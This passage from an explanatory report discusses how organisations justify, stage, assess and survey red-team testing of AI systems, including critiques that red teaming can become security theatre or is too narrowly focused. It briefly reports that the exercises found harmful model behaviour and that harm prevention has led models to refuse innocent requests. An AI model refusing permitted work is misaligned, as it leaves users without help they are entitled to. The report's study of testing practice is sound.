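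A bank can make a more honest case by estimating its own losses. If it expects one $10 million incident every ten years, its expected loss is $1 million a year, and a $2.1 million programme can't pay for itself even if it prevents every incident. The bank would then have to show that larger losses are plausible, that customers or regulators expect the testing, or that a smaller programme would be enough.

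### Whether the stages come in order

Microsoft had an AI red team for about six years before it announced its scanner, PyRIT, although automated scans usually come before a dedicated team. The small firm above may run scans for ten years and never have a team. Neither company has missed a stage it needed, because each chose the kind of testing that suited its situation.

Some steps still depend on others. A team can't write a useful regression test without an exact record of the original attack, and it can't tell whether a scan covers the product's worst risks until someone has worked out what those are. A dedicated team will waste its time if nobody is responsible for fixing the problems it finds. The Cloud Security Alliance treats the dependencies between its categories as guidance rather than strict requirements, which is sensible here too. An assessor should check whether a company's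 work has the support it needs, and shouldn't mark the company down for developing it in an unusual order.

Quick, informal tests are still useful in a mature programme. Forrester recommends attacking prototypes, because even a rough version can reveal design flaws.

### Security theatre and narrow testing

Feffer and colleagues argue that red teaming comes close to security theatre when companies or policymakers present it as the answer to every AI risk. Security theatre is visible effort that reassures people without making them safer. They examined six exercises, on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and the models at DEF CON. Every exercise found risky behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Only three produced public examples of the findings, and none came with a full account of its cost. Outsiders often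 couldn't tell whether the developers had fixed the problems.

Working under time limits, crowdworkers and visitors to live events spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so harder attacks may have gone untested. Internal teams have a conflict of interest when they should advise stopping a release, and outsiders who might give that advice usually can't enforce it.

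Feffer and colleagues concede that they saw only what the companies had published, so the companies may have done better work that they kept private. They also concede that in every case, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. A decision to release a model doesn't prove that the red teaming was theatre, because a company can repair the model first, as OpenAI did when it strengthened DALL-E 3's image filter. All six exercises also took place before 2024. The criticism is strongest on follow-up, where outsiders had to trust that somebody had acted on the findings.

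To avoid running an exercise just for show, the retailer can write down beforehand which results would delay the launch. Afterwards, it should list what the exercise changed in the product. If no result could have delayed the launch and nothing changed, the exercise served mainly to reassure people.

Feffer and colleagues also looked at which harms researchers study. Of 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that nearly everyone rejects, such as leaked private data. They think the balance is wrong, partly because efforts to prevent disputed harms have made models refuse innocent requests. Their sorting is debatable, since it puts bomb-making instructions in the disputed group. But the retailer should still test for leaked order histories and fraudulent refunds before debating what counts as a rude reply.

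Majumdar and colleagues think red teaming focuses too narrowly on models, and they want it to cover seven stages in the life of a system, from the first idea to retirement. At retirement, for example, testers would check what happens to stored data and to other software that relied on the system. They would also look for effects that no single reply reveals, such as customers coming to trust the assistant too much.

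Some teams already look beyond the model, which answers only part of the criticism. Microsoft's testers found an outdated video program, and NVIDIA's assessment framework includes governance, infrastructure and networks. But NVIDIA also keeps its assessments focused on machine-learning systems, and neither example involves asking whether a product should exist.

A better reply is that wider red teaming could become too vague to assess. Feffer and colleagues complain that the term already covers too many activities, and making one team responsible for everything from the business idea to the deleted backups would make this worse. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their approach would require organisations to change how they work, that methods from conventional security may not transfer to AI, and that the tools to support it don't yet exist. The retailer could adopt the easiest part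 of their proposal by holding one meeting before building anything and assigning somebody to argue against the product. The four testers can then concentrate on systems the company has decided to build.

### Whether higher maturity means fewer incidents

Neither SANS's announcement of its model nor the Cloud Security Alliance's guide to its own model gives evidence that companies at higher levels have fewer incidents. The closest figures come from *The State of AI Security and Governance* (2025), a Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by Google, which links mature governance to higher confidence, more staff training and more responsible innovation. Confidence is a poor measure of safety, though, because a company that has never looked for faults may also be confident.

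It would be difficult to study properly whether companies with mature programmes have fewer incidents. These companies detect a larger share of their incidents, so simple counts could make them look worse. If a mature company has 10 incidents and detects 9, while another has 20 and detects 4, the safer company will record more than twice as many. Mature companies may also run riskier systems, which is often why they invested in security. Researchers would need independent maturity grades, the same detection method at every company, and companies with similar products.

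They would also need a lot of companies. If 10% of companies at a low level and 5% at a high level have a serious incident each year, a study needs about 430 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the same formula as for comparing two scans. Until somebody does this work, a higher grade is evidence that a company tests more and keeps better records. Those practices may well make its systems safer, but the grade doesn't prove that they do.

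### How many organisations red-team their AI

Surveys give very different answers, largely because they ask different questions of different people.

| Who ran the survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SandboxAQ, a security vendor | More than 100 senior security leaders in the US and EU | 28% had done a full AI-specific security assessment |
| Applause, a testing company | More than 4,400 people | A third of organisations used rigorous testing such as red teaming |
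| Kiteworks, a security vendor | 225 security, IT and risk leaders | 6% of education organisations had red-teamed AI |
| McKinsey, a consultancy | Organisations in its 2026 survey | About 30% reached level 3 or higher of 4 in strategy, governance and controls on agents |

The SandboxAQ figure comes from BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025), and the Applause figure from Datacentre Solutions' *Over 70% of global organisations are developing AI applications*. All four organisations sell products or services to companies worried about AI, so none of these figures is independent. They give a plausible rough picture that most organisations don't yet test their AI systems thoroughly, but they can't support a precise estimate.

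The 6% figure for education is especially weak. THE Journal's *Education's AI Safety Blind Spot* (2026) reports that the 225 people came from ten industries. If education made up a tenth of the sample, 6% would be one or two organisations. If it was one organisation out of 17, which rounds to 6%, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 29%.

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) measures responsible AI in general, so a company could reach level 3 in governance without attacking any of its systems. SANS Institute (2026) reports from a survey of 536 practitioners that 61% now use AI in red team work. That figure counts people who use AI as a tool to attack systems of any kind, and it doesn't show how many of them have ever tested an AI system.
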